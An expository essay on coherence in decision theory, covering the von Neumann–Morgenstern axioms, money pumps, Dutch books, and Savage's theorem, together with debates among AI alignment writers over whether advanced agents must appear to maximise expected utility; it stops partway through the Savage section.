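# Coherence beyond the von Neumann–Morgenstern setting: subjective probabilities, overlapping outcomes and unrepeatable choices

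## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the claim about observed agents

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on its choices. An agent is anything that chooses, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a computer program. Much of the field concerns coherence, which depends on how an agent's preferences fit together, not on what the agent prefers. For example, it is incoherent to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea, though each preference is unremarkable on its own.

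The best-known formal standard of coherence comes from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s while developing game theory. The theorem concerns an agent that compares gambles with known odds. If the agent's preferences meet four conditions, one can assign each possible outcome a number, called its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility.

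Some writers on artificial intelligence have used the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem and related theorems to predict that a sufficiently capable agent will look to observers like a maximiser of expected utility. If mathematics alone guaranteed this, there would be fewer options for making such systems safe, because every safety method would have to work through the utility function. But the theorem is about which gambles an agent would prefer, and most of the difficulty lies in getting from those preferences to a prediction about what the agent will do.

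### Lotteries and the four axioms

The theorem starts from a finite set of outcomes the agent can end up with, exactly one of which will occur. A lottery assigns known probabilities, summing to 1, to those outcomes. A sure thing is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1. Lotteries can also have other lotteries as prizes. If p and r are lotteries and a is a number between 0 and 1, then ap + (1 − a)r stands for facing p with probability a and r otherwise. The theory treats this compound lottery as the simple lottery one gets by multiplying the probabilities through, so it leaves out any thrill or dread the agent feels at gambling in two stages.

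Preference is a relation between lotteries. Write p ≽ q when the agent finds p at least as good as q, p ≻ q when it finds p strictly better, and p ∼ q when it is indifferent. VNM coherence consists in satisfying four axioms for all lotteries p, q and r:

- Completeness: p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≽ q ≽ r, then for some a from 0 to 1, ap + (1 − a)r ∼ q.
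- Independence: for every a above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q if and only if ap + (1 − a)r ≽ aq + (1 − a)r.

The completeness axiom doesn't allow an agent to find two options incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. How demanding the axiom is depends on what a preference is. Most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains choices, and an agent may have no such judgement about some pairs of options. Many economists take it to be the choice itself, or a disposition to choose, in which case completeness holds automatically because the agent has to pick something.

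Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its probability. Many people say they would accept no chance of death for $10, but they cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small risk of being killed.

Independence is the axiom that makes a lottery's utility the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. If two lotteries share a component, the shared part should make no difference to which one the agent prefers. The economist Muhamet Yildiz (2014), in *Microeconomic Theory III*, states the axiom as an "if and only if", whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the step from the ranking of p and q to the ranking of the mixtures. The one-way version is too weak because it allows preferences that no utility function fits. Suppose someone cares only that there is *some* chance of a prize,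 and so is indifferent between a 1% chance of it and certainty, but ranks no chance at all below both. These preferences satisfy the one-way version and the other three axioms, yet expected utility would have to rise with the probability of the prize. The two-way version rules them out. If "prize" and "nothing" are each mixed half-and-half with "prize", this person is indifferent between the results, so the axiom would require them to be indifferent between prize and nothing, which they are not. The axiom must also be restricted to a above 0, as it is in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making Under Risk*, because at a = 0 both mixtures are r, and the two-way version would imply indifference between everything.

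### From preferences to a utility function

According to the theorem, preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q if and only if Σ u(o)p(o) ≥ Σ u(o)q(o),

where the sums run over the outcomes o. Each sum is the expected utility of a lottery. The function u is unique up to a positive affine transformation: any other function that does the job has the form αu + β, with α greater than 0.

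The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a small example with holidays. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. That ordering says nothing about whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To find out, offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between the other two, and vary the odds until the traveller is indifferent. Suppose this happens when the gamble gives Cardiff with probability 3/4 and Amsterdam with probability 1/4. Set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1. Then

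u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

The two endpoints are arbitrary. If we multiply the first scale by 4 and add 1, Amsterdam is at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5. Bangkok is still three-quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Ratios of utility differences like this one stay the same under any permitted change of scale, but calling one outcome "twice as good" as another is meaningless, as is comparing one traveller's numbers with someone else's.

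That single indifference also determines choices the traveller has never faced, such as one between a coin toss for Bangkok or Cardiff and a gamble with a 90% chance of Cardiff and a 10% chance of Amsterdam. The expected utilities are 0.875 and 0.9, so the traveller must prefer the second. The same answer follows directly from the axioms. By independence, we can replace Bangkok in the coin toss with the gamble the traveller finds equally good. The coin toss then amounts to a 7/8 chance of Cardiff and a 1/8 chance of Amsterdam, which is worse than a 9/10 chance of Cardiff and a 1/10 chance of Amsterdam.

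The general proof works the same way. By continuity, each outcome is as good to the agent as some gamble between the best outcome and the worst. Independence allows each outcome in a lottery to be replaced with its equivalent gamble. Every lottery then reduces to a probability of getting the best outcome rather than the worst, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher probability. This doesn't imply that the agent computes or feels utilities. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, notes that many decision theorists regard utilities as a convenient way to represent preferences, while others regard them as a measure of how strongly the agent desires things.

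### What the set-up takes for granted

The theorem, in Thoma's phrase, "takes probabilities for granted". Von Neumann and Morgenstern preferred to read them as long-run frequencies, because they were using probability to build a measure of utility and did not want another subjective quantity in the foundations. Their mathematics works just as well with an agent's credences, meaning its degrees of belief, but only if those credences are precise and we already know them. Yildiz follows the usual textbook distinction between risk, where the problem states the probabilities, and uncertainty, where the agent has to form its own beliefs, and classes the VNM theorem under risk. Most real choices involve uncertainty. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mountaineer with good weather records for the region still has to decide how far those records apply to this mountain today.

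The outcomes in the theorem are mutually exclusive. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed this because it avoids the question of how having one prize affects the value of another. If the prizes are a left glove and a right glove, the utility function assigns a number to winning either glove, but not to owning both unless "both gloves" is listed as a separate outcome.

The preferences cover far more comparisons than anyone could observe. Even with three holiday destinations there are infinitely many lotteries, and completeness applies to every pair of them. The traveller takes one trip, and that choice shows at most one comparison. Once the traveller has gone to Bangkok, the other comparisons are questions about what the traveller would have done. Asking again next year doesn't help much, because someone just back from Bangkok may well feel differently about going there.

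The four axioms also constrain an agent's preferences only at a single moment. Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that preferences between events in different periods raise further problems, and they avoided those problems by placing all the events at one standard time, preferably in the near future. An agent that ranks Bangkok above Cardiff at noon and Cardiff above Bangkok at one o'clock can therefore be VNM-coherent at both times.

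For measuring how much someone values sure outcomes, which is the theorem's original job, these are reasonable simplifications. Predicting behaviour asks more of them.

### Yudkowsky's claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI alignment, set out the prediction in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He begins by arguing that violations of coherence correspond to visible losses. Suppose an agent will pay $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, another $50 to go on to San Jose, and $50 more to return to Berkeley. After three rides, it is back where it started and has lost $150. Decision theorists call this kind of loop a money pump.

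His other illustration, a simplified version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, concerns independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Many also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with a 90% chance of nothing mixed into each, so holding both preferences violates independence. To show how this could lose you money, Yudkowsky imagines a switch initially set to the 10% chance of $1 million. You pay a penny to move it to the 9% chance of $5 million. A ten-sided die then comes up 9, which rules out the 90% chance of nothing and leaves you with the original choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million. You pay another penny to move the switch back.

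The claim about optimisation is that a process strong and general enough to produce a very capable agent should also remove behaviour that causes the agent a loss it could easily avoid. The agent may notice the wasted fares and change its own habits, its programmers may notice them, or reinforcement learning or natural selection may favour variants that stay at home. None of these processes has to be aimed at coherence, as long as particular cases of incoherence show up as losses.

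Yudkowsky's conclusion about such agents is that "we do not think we can predict, in advance, any coherence violation", because an agent could easily fix any violation that a human could easily foresee. It follows, according to Arbital's companion page *Coherence theorems*, that a very advanced AI will probably look to us as if it had a consistent utility function and probabilistic beliefs. Yudkowsky does not conclude that such agents will *be* coherent, because perfect coherence takes too much computation. For example, a capable but limited agent may give a mathematical statement a low probability, then give a higher probability to that statement together with a lemma that helps to prove it, because it thinks of a proof once it sees the lemma. This is incoherent, since two statements can never be jointly more probable than one of them alone.

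Arbital also lists ways the argument might fail. Some incoherence may not harm the agent, in which case nothing removes it. An optimisation process may leave a particular kind of incoherence in place if the agent itself also tolerates it. Someone might get a powerful system by running known algorithms with a lot of computing power and preventing the system from modifying itself. There might also be an undiscovered alternative that is better than probability theory and expected utility. For that reason, Yudkowsky advises against any method of building AI that is safe only if the prediction comes true.

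So the claim as a whole is a forecast about optimisation, not a theorem. Mathematics supports only its first step, which links violations of coherence to losses. Even there, the two illustrations rely on more than the axioms. The passenger arrives in each city in turn, whereas in the VNM setting only one outcome occurs. For the loop to count as a loss, the passenger's tastes must also stay the same during the journey, and being in Berkeley at the end must count as the same outcome as being in Berkeley at the start.

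### Ngo's diagnosis

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, pointed out this gap in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, first published on his blog on 11 February 2019. He was following up an objection by Rohin Shah, another researcher in the field, that any behaviour maximises the expectation of *some* utility function. The original post named two differences between Yudkowsky's claim and the VNM setting. The claim is about observed behaviour over time, while the theorem is about hypothetical preferences at a single moment. Ngo later found several problems with his framing and edited the post heavily. The revised version adds a third difference, which is that agents in the real world have imperfect information. They have to rely on their own estimates, while VNM choices are between known lotteries with fixed probabilities.

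From this Ngo concludes that VNM coherence "is not well-defined" in the setting the claim is about. Suppose we have a complete log of an agent's actions over a year. The axioms apply to a ranking of all lotteries, but the log contains only a finite number of actions. It doesn't record the probabilities the agent attached to their results or which results it regarded as the same. Until someone adds a rule for deriving rankings from logs, the agent neither satisfies nor violates the axioms, so Ngo's objection is stronger than saying that they are hard to check. A rigorous version of Yudkowsky's claim therefore needs a new definition of coherence. Ngo tried one based on momentary states of the world and another based on the world's whole course over time. He was satisfied with neither, and finally recommended giving up formal coherence as a predictor of behaviour.

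Ngo's diagnosis of the VNM theorem, which he picked as a representative of a family of theorems, doesn't automatically apply to the others, so one has to examine each separately. For example, Arbital also lists Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which comes closer to the setting of the claim because it deals with an agent that receives observations and acts on them. But it takes the agent's utility function as given, and that is half of what someone watching the agent would have to work out.

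A less formal reply in discussion of the post was that surely nobody expects a superintelligent machine to be predictably stupid, whether or not anyone can formalise "stupid". Ngo answered that what counts as stupid depends on the goal, and that violating the VNM axioms may be the best strategy for an agent whose goal is to follow certain rules of conduct. This seems right, but the intuition still holds for any agent whose goals we already know something about. For example, a passenger who only wants to be somewhere nice but keeps paying for the round trip is wasting money.

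### Policies, histories and decision processes

To model choices over time, Ngo used a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of repeated choice. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the world and takes an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Usually each step also brings a numerical reward, and the agent tries to maximize the total. Ngo leaves out the rewards and treats the whole universe as an MDP in which a state is a snapshot of everything at one instant.

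The taxi passenger's situation can be modelled as a very small MDP with three states, one for each city, and two actions, "stay" and "ride". Riding takes the passenger to the next city on the loop with probability 0.9; otherwise the taxi breaks down and the passenger remains where they are. A history is a sequence of states and actions, such as Berkeley, ride, San Francisco, ride, San Francisco, in which the second taxi broke down. A history that runs from the start of the process to its end is a trajectory. A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action after every possible history. It may depend only on the current state, as in "ride unless you are in San Francisco", or require the passenger to keep count, as in "ride twice, then stay".

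In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent sees only a signal of the state. Suppose the passenger can't tell which city this is and can see only whether there is fog, which has probability 0.8 in San Francisco and 0.2 in each of the other two cities. A passenger who starts with equal credence in all three cities and then sees fog should have a credence of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 2/3, in San Francisco and 1/6 in each of the others. Because the passenger can't see the state, the policy has to depend on what the passenger has seen and done.

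An onlooker who knows the city is San Francisco sees the passenger hail a taxi. The passenger may know this too and prefer to be in San Jose, or may want to be in San Francisco but believe the city is Berkeley.

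## What coherence can mean, and what a definition must do

Before asking whether the taxi passenger is coherent, the onlooker has to decide what the word means. Writers use it for at least three properties, and some of their disagreements arise because they switch between them.

### Preferences, strategies and records

VNM coherence is a property of preferences, and people can have it whether or not they ever act on those preferences.

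Other writers call an agent coherent if it avoids dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. These respects can be different goods, such as money and location, or different ways the world might turn out. Coherence in this sense depends on what the agent wants, what it does and what else it could have done.

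Economists who study purchase records usually ask whether a record is rationalisable, meaning that some beliefs and some utility function, from a class stated in advance, would make every choice in the record optimal. An onlooker can check this without knowing what the agent believes or wants.

An agent can easily have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a passenger violates the axioms by preferring San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose. If only one taxi comes all day, and it goes from Berkeley to San Francisco, the passenger pays once and gets somewhere they like better. They have not followed a dominated strategy, and anyone who likes San Francisco might have made the same trip. A second passenger has VNM-coherent preferences at every moment but stops liking San Francisco overnight. This passenger pays to leave Berkeley on Monday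 and pays to return on Tuesday, and no fixed ranking of the two cities makes both choices optimal.

### How a money pump works

The usual way to connect the axioms with dominated strategies is a money pump like the loop of taxi rides. Suppose an agent prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and would pay slightly more than $1 to swap any flavor for the one it prefers. It starts with a tub of vanilla and $10. A trader offers to swap the vanilla for strawberry, then the strawberry for chocolate, then the chocolate for vanilla, charging $1 each time. If the agent accepts every offer, it ends with vanilla and $7. If it had refused every offer, it would have kept the vanilla and the $10, so accepting was a dominated strategy.

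The pump works only if the agent is willing to pay for each swap. If it likes strawberry only 50 cents better than vanilla, the trader can't charge $1 and has to charge less. As with the taxi rides, the agent's tastes also have to stay the same. If they change during the afternoon, it is unclear which tastes we should use to measure the loss.

The agent's knowledge of the offers also matters. Suppose it knows all three in advance, and that a refusal ends the trading. It can predict that once it has chocolate it will pay to get vanilla back, so buying chocolate means ending up with vanilla and $7. It would rather have strawberry and $9, so it buys the strawberry and refuses the chocolate, having paid $1 for a flavour it prefers to the one it started with. Decision theorists have designed more elaborate pumps that exploit agents who look ahead. The simple pump exploits only an agent that considers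 each offer without anticipating the next, and that agent's loss may be due to its ignorance rather than its preferences.

### Thornley's argument

Writers on AI often treat the link between the axioms and such losses as something mathematicians have proved. EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that nobody has. EJT is the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wrote the post during a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. He reconstructs the argument he is criticising like this:

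- There are theorems according to which an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility.
- Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
- So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

He argues against the premise about theorems. In an appendix he quotes fourteen posts, papers and talks that he thinks rely on it, including both Arbital pages and Shah's criticism of Yudkowsky. He then goes through the results people cite.

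The VNM theorem, Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem all link a set of axioms to the existence of a utility function. Savage's theorem also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. None of the three implies that an agent that violates the axioms will suffer losses.

Dutch book arguments *are* about losses, because a Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee that you lose money. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, and so spend $1.20 to collect $1. A bookmaker can do this to an agent only if the agent's credences break the rules of probability or the agent updates them in the wrong way. This constrains beliefs but not preferences, so the ice-cream buyer could have flawless credences about the weather. Under Cox's theorem, which is also about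 beliefs, degrees of belief that meet certain conditions have the structure of probabilities.

The complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument requires, because it concerns dominated policies. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that agents without such preferences will lose anything.

That leaves money pumps, which rest on assumptions one can reasonably deny. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives a money pump for each of the VNM axioms, but the pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. EJT therefore concentrates on completeness. An agent violates completeness if it has a preferential gap between two options, which means that the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent, and adding a small bonus to either doesn't create a preference.

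Suppose someone has a gap of this kind between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and the gap remains when a dollar is added to the egg. They start with the egg and a dollar. They might swap both for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, which would leave them a dollar down. But their preferences don't force them to make the second swap. EJT suggests a simple policy of never choosing anything they consider worse than an option they have already turned down. Under this policy, once they have given up the egg and the dollar, they won't accept the egg alone, so they keep the album.

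EJT shows that this policy never requires agents to act against their preferences, provided that their strict preferences are transitive, they know which offers are coming and they can predict their own later choices. Such agents pass up an option only if they foresee a later one that they don't consider worse, which they can then choose. EJT agreed to limit the policy to choices between which the agent has learned nothing new, after a commenter raised a case like the following. Suppose you turn down $4 in favour of a coin toss for $10 or nothing, lose the toss, and are then offered $3. You should take the $3, even though you have already refused $4.

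### What his critics said

Many of the comments were about the title. In any ordinary sense of the words, the VNM theorem is a coherence theorem. One commenter also doubted that people believe a claim as strong as the one EJT attacked, since a very powerful AI could easily violate the axioms over something trivial that never comes up. EJT answered that he was attacking a weaker claim, that every agent we can't represent as an expected-utility maximiser would pursue a dominated strategy in at least *some* possible situation. The commenter's example doesn't refute this claim, which covers situations that never arise, but an agent with gaps in its preferences and the right policy does.

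Another commenter tried to supply the missing theorem. The commenter argued that agents with cyclic preferences will pay a penny for each step round the cycle, so agents that avoid losses have transitive preferences. Agents with a gap between two goods don't object to swapping them in either direction, so a trader can use the gap to complete a cycle. The commenter concluded that avoiding losses requires completeness too, and relied on the complete class theorem for the rest of the argument. EJT replied that his policy stops traders from using the gaps, and that the penny argument rules out only cycles. Transitivity is a stronger condition, because an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but doesn't prefer A to C, violates it without having a cycle.

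How strongly money pumps support transitivity remained in dispute. If the agent is indifferent between A and C, a trader can charge it $1 to move from C to B and $1 to move from B to A, then pay it $1 to go back to C. EJT accepted that this leaves the agent $1 poorer. If the agent instead has a gap between A and C, it might choose C when A is also free, then pay a penny for B and another penny for A. An agent that foresees this takes A at the start. But a commenter pointed out that it would also pay a penny for A at the start, because otherwise it would end up paying two. Without the later offers, it might choose C for free, so it seems to be paying to have fewer options. EJT was inclined to call this irrational, though the agent never ends up with an outcome it likes less than another it could have had. He also said he had become less confident that advanced agents would know their offers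 in advance, and without that assumption the pump seems to work.

Several commenters raised another objection that matters more for predicting behaviour, which is that decision theory is about what agents do, whatever goes on inside them. An agent that always respects its own past choices will act just like an agent with complete preferences once it has made enough choices. EJT agreed that this happens if the past choices are varied enough, but said it might take a very long time or never happen. For example, someone who has once taken the egg over the album has to act as if they prefer the egg to a slightly damaged album, but they may still have a gap between the egg and the undamaged album.

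He also argued that we can't predict anything from coherence arguments until we specify what the agent's preferences are about. If the ice-cream buyer cares about flavours, it is wasting money and we might expect it to stop, but if it cares about the sequence of trades, it is getting what it wants and has no reason to change. Once we have specified what the preferences are about, gaps can show up in behaviour like any other feature of preferences.

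EJT seems to be right that none of these results is the theorem the argument requires, but his critics have a point about what an onlooker would see. An agent with gaps in its preferences violates the VNM axioms but avoids dominated strategies, and its record of choices may well be rationalisable. Whether to call it coherent depends on which of these properties we mean.

### How a definition can fail

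A definition of coherence for observed agents fails if it doesn't apply to the data we have. The VNM axioms, for example, don't apply when we have only a log of taxi rides.

Adding a rule for reading preferences off the log creates a new difficulty, because many rules are consistent with the same log but yield different preferences. Suppose a passenger pays to go from Berkeley to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley. If the outcomes are cities, the passenger's preferences are cyclic. If the outcomes are cities at particular times, there is no cycle, because Berkeley at noon and Berkeley at three o'clock are different outcomes.

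If we call the passenger coherent whenever *some* reading makes the rides optimal, the definition becomes vacuous. Shah objected that one can always find such a reading by giving a high utility to whatever the agent does.

These failures need different remedies. Asking the passenger what they wanted might tell us which reading is right, but it wouldn't help with a vacuous definition, because every possible answer would satisfy it.

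### Four tests

A definition that could support predictions about real agents should pass four tests:

- Applicability: an observer can apply it to data that someone could actually have. This comes from Ngo's diagnosis.
- Content: some possible behaviour fails it. This comes from Shah's objection.
- Tolerance: it doesn't condemn plainly reasonable preferences. This comes from an objection, which Shah also raised, to treating outcomes as snapshots of the world. Someone who wants to climb a mountain on foot doesn't regard arriving by cable car as just as good, though the view from the top is the same. EJT's defence of preferential gaps raises a similar worry about completeness.
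- Cost: failing it costs the agent something by its own lights. This comes from the money-pump arguments. Without such a cost, there is no reason to expect capable agents to stop failing it.

The cost test doesn't require the losses to be certain or large. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the arguments don't imply that advanced systems must satisfy the axioms, but they do suggest "non-zero pressure" in that direction. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace, the project's founder, similarly argued against Shah that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, as long as it makes some behaviour more likely. One reply to her was that a probabilistic argument doesn't solve the problem, because on the most straightforward behavioural reading every agent already maximises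 expected utility. Nothing can push an agent towards a condition it can't help satisfying, so even an argument about pressures needs a definition of coherence that an agent could fail to meet.

It is hard for a definition to pass all the tests at once. If people can care about whole histories, the climber can count as coherent, but if any history can have any utility, so can every other behaviour. Restricting outcomes to snapshots gives the definition some content again, but makes the climber incoherent. Cost and applicability conflict in a similar way. The log shows that the passenger spent $150, but a passenger who enjoys riding in taxis has lost nothing they would rather have kept. The onlooker is trying to find out, among other things, what the agent counts as a loss.

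Each existing notion of coherence has a problem. VNM coherence, as it stands, fails the applicability test. Avoiding dominated strategies passes the cost test by definition, but an onlooker who doesn't know the agent's preferences can't tell which strategies are dominated. Rationalisability starts from the data, but whether it has any content depends on which beliefs and utilities one allows. It may also do badly on the cost test. The passenger who stopped liking San Francisco overnight left a record that no fixed ranking of cities explains, even though each ride took them where they wanted to go.

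### Giving up or looking further

Ngo's advice to stop using formal coherence as a predictor is sensible for anyone who needs a prediction now and has no definition that passes the tests. He lost confidence in the definitions he had tried in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, but still stood by its "broad thrust". However, two failed definitions are weak evidence that nobody can find a better one.

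A critical reviewer of Shah's post thought Shah had misread Yudkowsky, who claimed only that *if* an agent pursues goals, then expected utility is the right mathematics for describing it. The reviewer agreed with Shah that this claim implies very little until one restricts which utility functions are allowed. The reviewer's preferred model of how an agent should learn in a complicated environment didn't look like expected-utility maximisation. One could describe it that way, but the description left too much of the agent's behaviour unspecified.

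The reviewer took this as a sign that the VNM theorem and its relatives have the wrong setting and assumptions for studying agents with goals, and recommended looking for better ones. Decision theorists began early to replace one of those assumptions, that the probabilities are given as part of the problem.

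## Deriving probabilities from preferences

Suppose the passenger in Berkeley is considering a taxi to San Francisco, and nobody knows how often taxis break down. The passenger's utilities are 1 for reaching San Francisco, 0 for paying the fare and getting stuck in Berkeley, and 0.6 for staying in Berkeley and keeping the money. If the taxi arrives with probability p, the ride has an expected utility of p, so the passenger should take it when p is above 0.6. But the VNM theorem doesn't supply p, and without a value for p, "take the taxi" could be any of a family of lotteries, one for each p from 0 to 1. The passenger can rank all of those lotteries coherently, but the ranking doesn't determine whether to ride.

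The passenger's own credence could serve as p, but only if their credences obey the rules of probability. The VNM axioms give no reason to expect this, because they apply only to lotteries whose probabilities already sum to 1.

### A dispute about the VNM theorem

Two commenters on an online forum disagreed about how serious this gap is. The first argued that the VNM theorem isn't really a coherence theorem, because it takes probabilities as an input. In Yudkowsky's version of the Allais puzzle, someone pays a penny to move a switch and another penny to move it back. The commenter pointed out that this is a sure loss only if the stated odds are right. Someone who believes that moving the switch changes the odds may think both moves are worth paying for. Finance has a similar distinction between true arbitrage, which makes money whatever happens, and "statistical arbitrage", which makes money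 only if the trader's model is correct. The commenter illustrated the difference with the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in the 1990s. On this view, only a theorem that derives probabilities from choices alone could justify expecting capable agents to maximise expected utility.

The second commenter replied that one source of agreed chances, such as a well-tested coin, is enough to measure all other credences. Suppose you prefer A to B, and you are indifferent between a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B and a deal that gives you A if it rains and B if it doesn't. Then your credence in rain is 60%.

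The first commenter accepted that this method works where it applies, but doubted that it always applies, because an agent may not have one part that forms beliefs and another that uses them to make choices. It may then be impossible to construct a lottery to which the agent attaches a chosen probability. This seems the weaker objection, since the method needs only an agent that chooses as if the coin were fair. The commenter also objected that the VNM theorem doesn't explain why an agent would have probabilities. The reply to this is incomplete, because nothing in the VNM axioms makes the method's numbers for rain and no rain sum to 1. It could give 60% for both.

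### Betting prices

The philosopher Frank Ramsey connected credences with betting in 1926, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti did the same a few years later. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a simple version of the idea. A unit bet on a proposition pays £1 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. You believe the proposition to degree x if you would buy the bet for up to £x and sell it for £x or more.

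According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, de Finetti called degrees of belief coherent if no set of bets at the corresponding prices guarantees a loss. The person with a credence of 0.6 in both rain and no rain fails this test. Buying both 60-cent tickets leaves them with these net results:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on rain | +40¢ | −60¢ |
| Ticket on no rain | −60¢ | +40¢ |
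| Both tickets | −20¢ | −20¢ |

Prices that are too low also guarantee a loss. If the person values each ticket at 40 cents, a bookmaker buys both for 80 cents and collects $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* uses prices of 51 cents, at which the buyer of both tickets loses only 2 cents. But the bookmaker can raise the loss to $200 by using tickets that pay $10,000.

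The same method works for events that can't happen together. Suppose it can't both rain and snow on a certain day, and someone prices a ticket on rain at 30 cents, one on snow at 20 cents, and one on "rain or snow" at 60 cents. The bookmaker sells this person the combined ticket for 60 cents and buys the other two from them for a total of 50 cents. If the combined ticket pays, the person must pay the same amount on one of the other two, so they lose 10 cents whatever the weather.

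The Dutch book theorem covers every case of this kind. If someone's prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. The rules are that no probability is negative, that a logical truth has probability 1, and that the probability that one of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that if prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The argument needs both theorems, because obeying the rules would have little point if a bookmaker could exploit you anyway.

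Even so, people with bad credences don't have to lose money. They can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. They can even profit, since someone who sells both 60-cent tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1. The philosopher Alan Hájek used this to construct a parallel "Czech book" argument for breaking the rules, then showed that its conclusion can be avoided by assuming that people accept bets that look favourable to them as well as bets that look fair. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain will then also sell both tickets at 60 cents, so coherent people don't miss out on the sure gain.

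Logical truths are a harder case for the argument. If you have to price a ticket on a provable mathematical statement, any price below $1 exposes you to a sure loss. But a middling price may still be sensible if you haven't seen a proof.

Prices also measure belief only if each extra dollar is worth the same to you however much money you have. Someone might refuse to pay $5,000 for a ticket that pays $10,000 if a coin they think is fair lands heads, because losing $5,000 would hurt them more than winning $5,000 would help.

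*Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) extends the betting approach to agents whose rewards we already know. A contract here assigns a gain or loss to each possible event. For every contract, the agent must accept it, reject it, or be willing to do either. Sums and positive multiples of acceptable contracts must also be acceptable. The agent must accept a contract that can't lose, and must not accept one that loses in every event. It follows that there is exactly one set of probabilities under which the agent accepts contracts with a positive expected reward and rejects those with a negative one. For instance, if an agent is willing either to accept or to reject a contract that pays $2 if it rains and costs $3 if it doesn't, its probability of rain must be 0.6, since 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3. The buyer of the two 60-cent tickets breaks these rules, because the two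 contracts they accept add up to a loss of 20 cents in every event.

Requiring an agent to have a verdict on every contract is demanding. Sunehag and Hutter note that an agent with only one task may not need probabilities. An agent choosing between two pizza companies with equally good pizzas at the same price only needs to believe that one is more likely to deliver on time.

Ramsey mentioned Dutch books only in passing. His main method was to measure utilities and credences together, without relying on money. He looked for a proposition the agent doesn't care about in itself, such as "the coin will land heads", and two outcomes, one of which the agent prefers. If the agent doesn't mind which outcome goes with heads and which with tails, its credence in heads is 1/2. We can then use the coin to measure utilities, much as we used the gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Once we have the utilities,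 we can work out other credences. For example, if the Berkeley passenger is indifferent between riding and staying, their credence that the taxi will arrive must be 0.6. Three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey gave up his psychological reading of these numbers and treated the rules of probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximise expected utility.

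### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage worked out the most influential theory of this kind in 1954. In his theory, a state is a way the world might be, described fully enough to determine what each available option would lead to. A consequence is what the agent ends up with, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. Thoma gives the example of someone deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat. The two states are that the boat is seaworthy and that it isn't. Living on the boat leads to a year afloat without storm damage if the boat is seaworthy and with storm damage if it isn't. Staying at home leads to life as usual in both states.

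Savage starts only from preferences between acts. We can find out which of two events someone thinks is more likely by offering the same prize on each and seeing which offer they prefer. If they would rather win $100 when the boat is seaworthy than when a coin lands heads, they think the boat is more likely to be seaworthy than the coin is to land heads.

We can turn such comparisons into a number by using a pack of 100 numbered cards, from which one will be drawn. Suppose the person doesn't mind which card a prize depends on. We infer from this indifference that they treat the cards as equally likely. If they would rather bet on the boat than on any 62 cards, but would rather bet on 63 cards than on the boat, their credence in the boat lies between 0.62 and 0.63. A larger pack narrows the range. Savage's axioms guarantee that finer divisions of this kind always exist, which requires infinitely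 many states.

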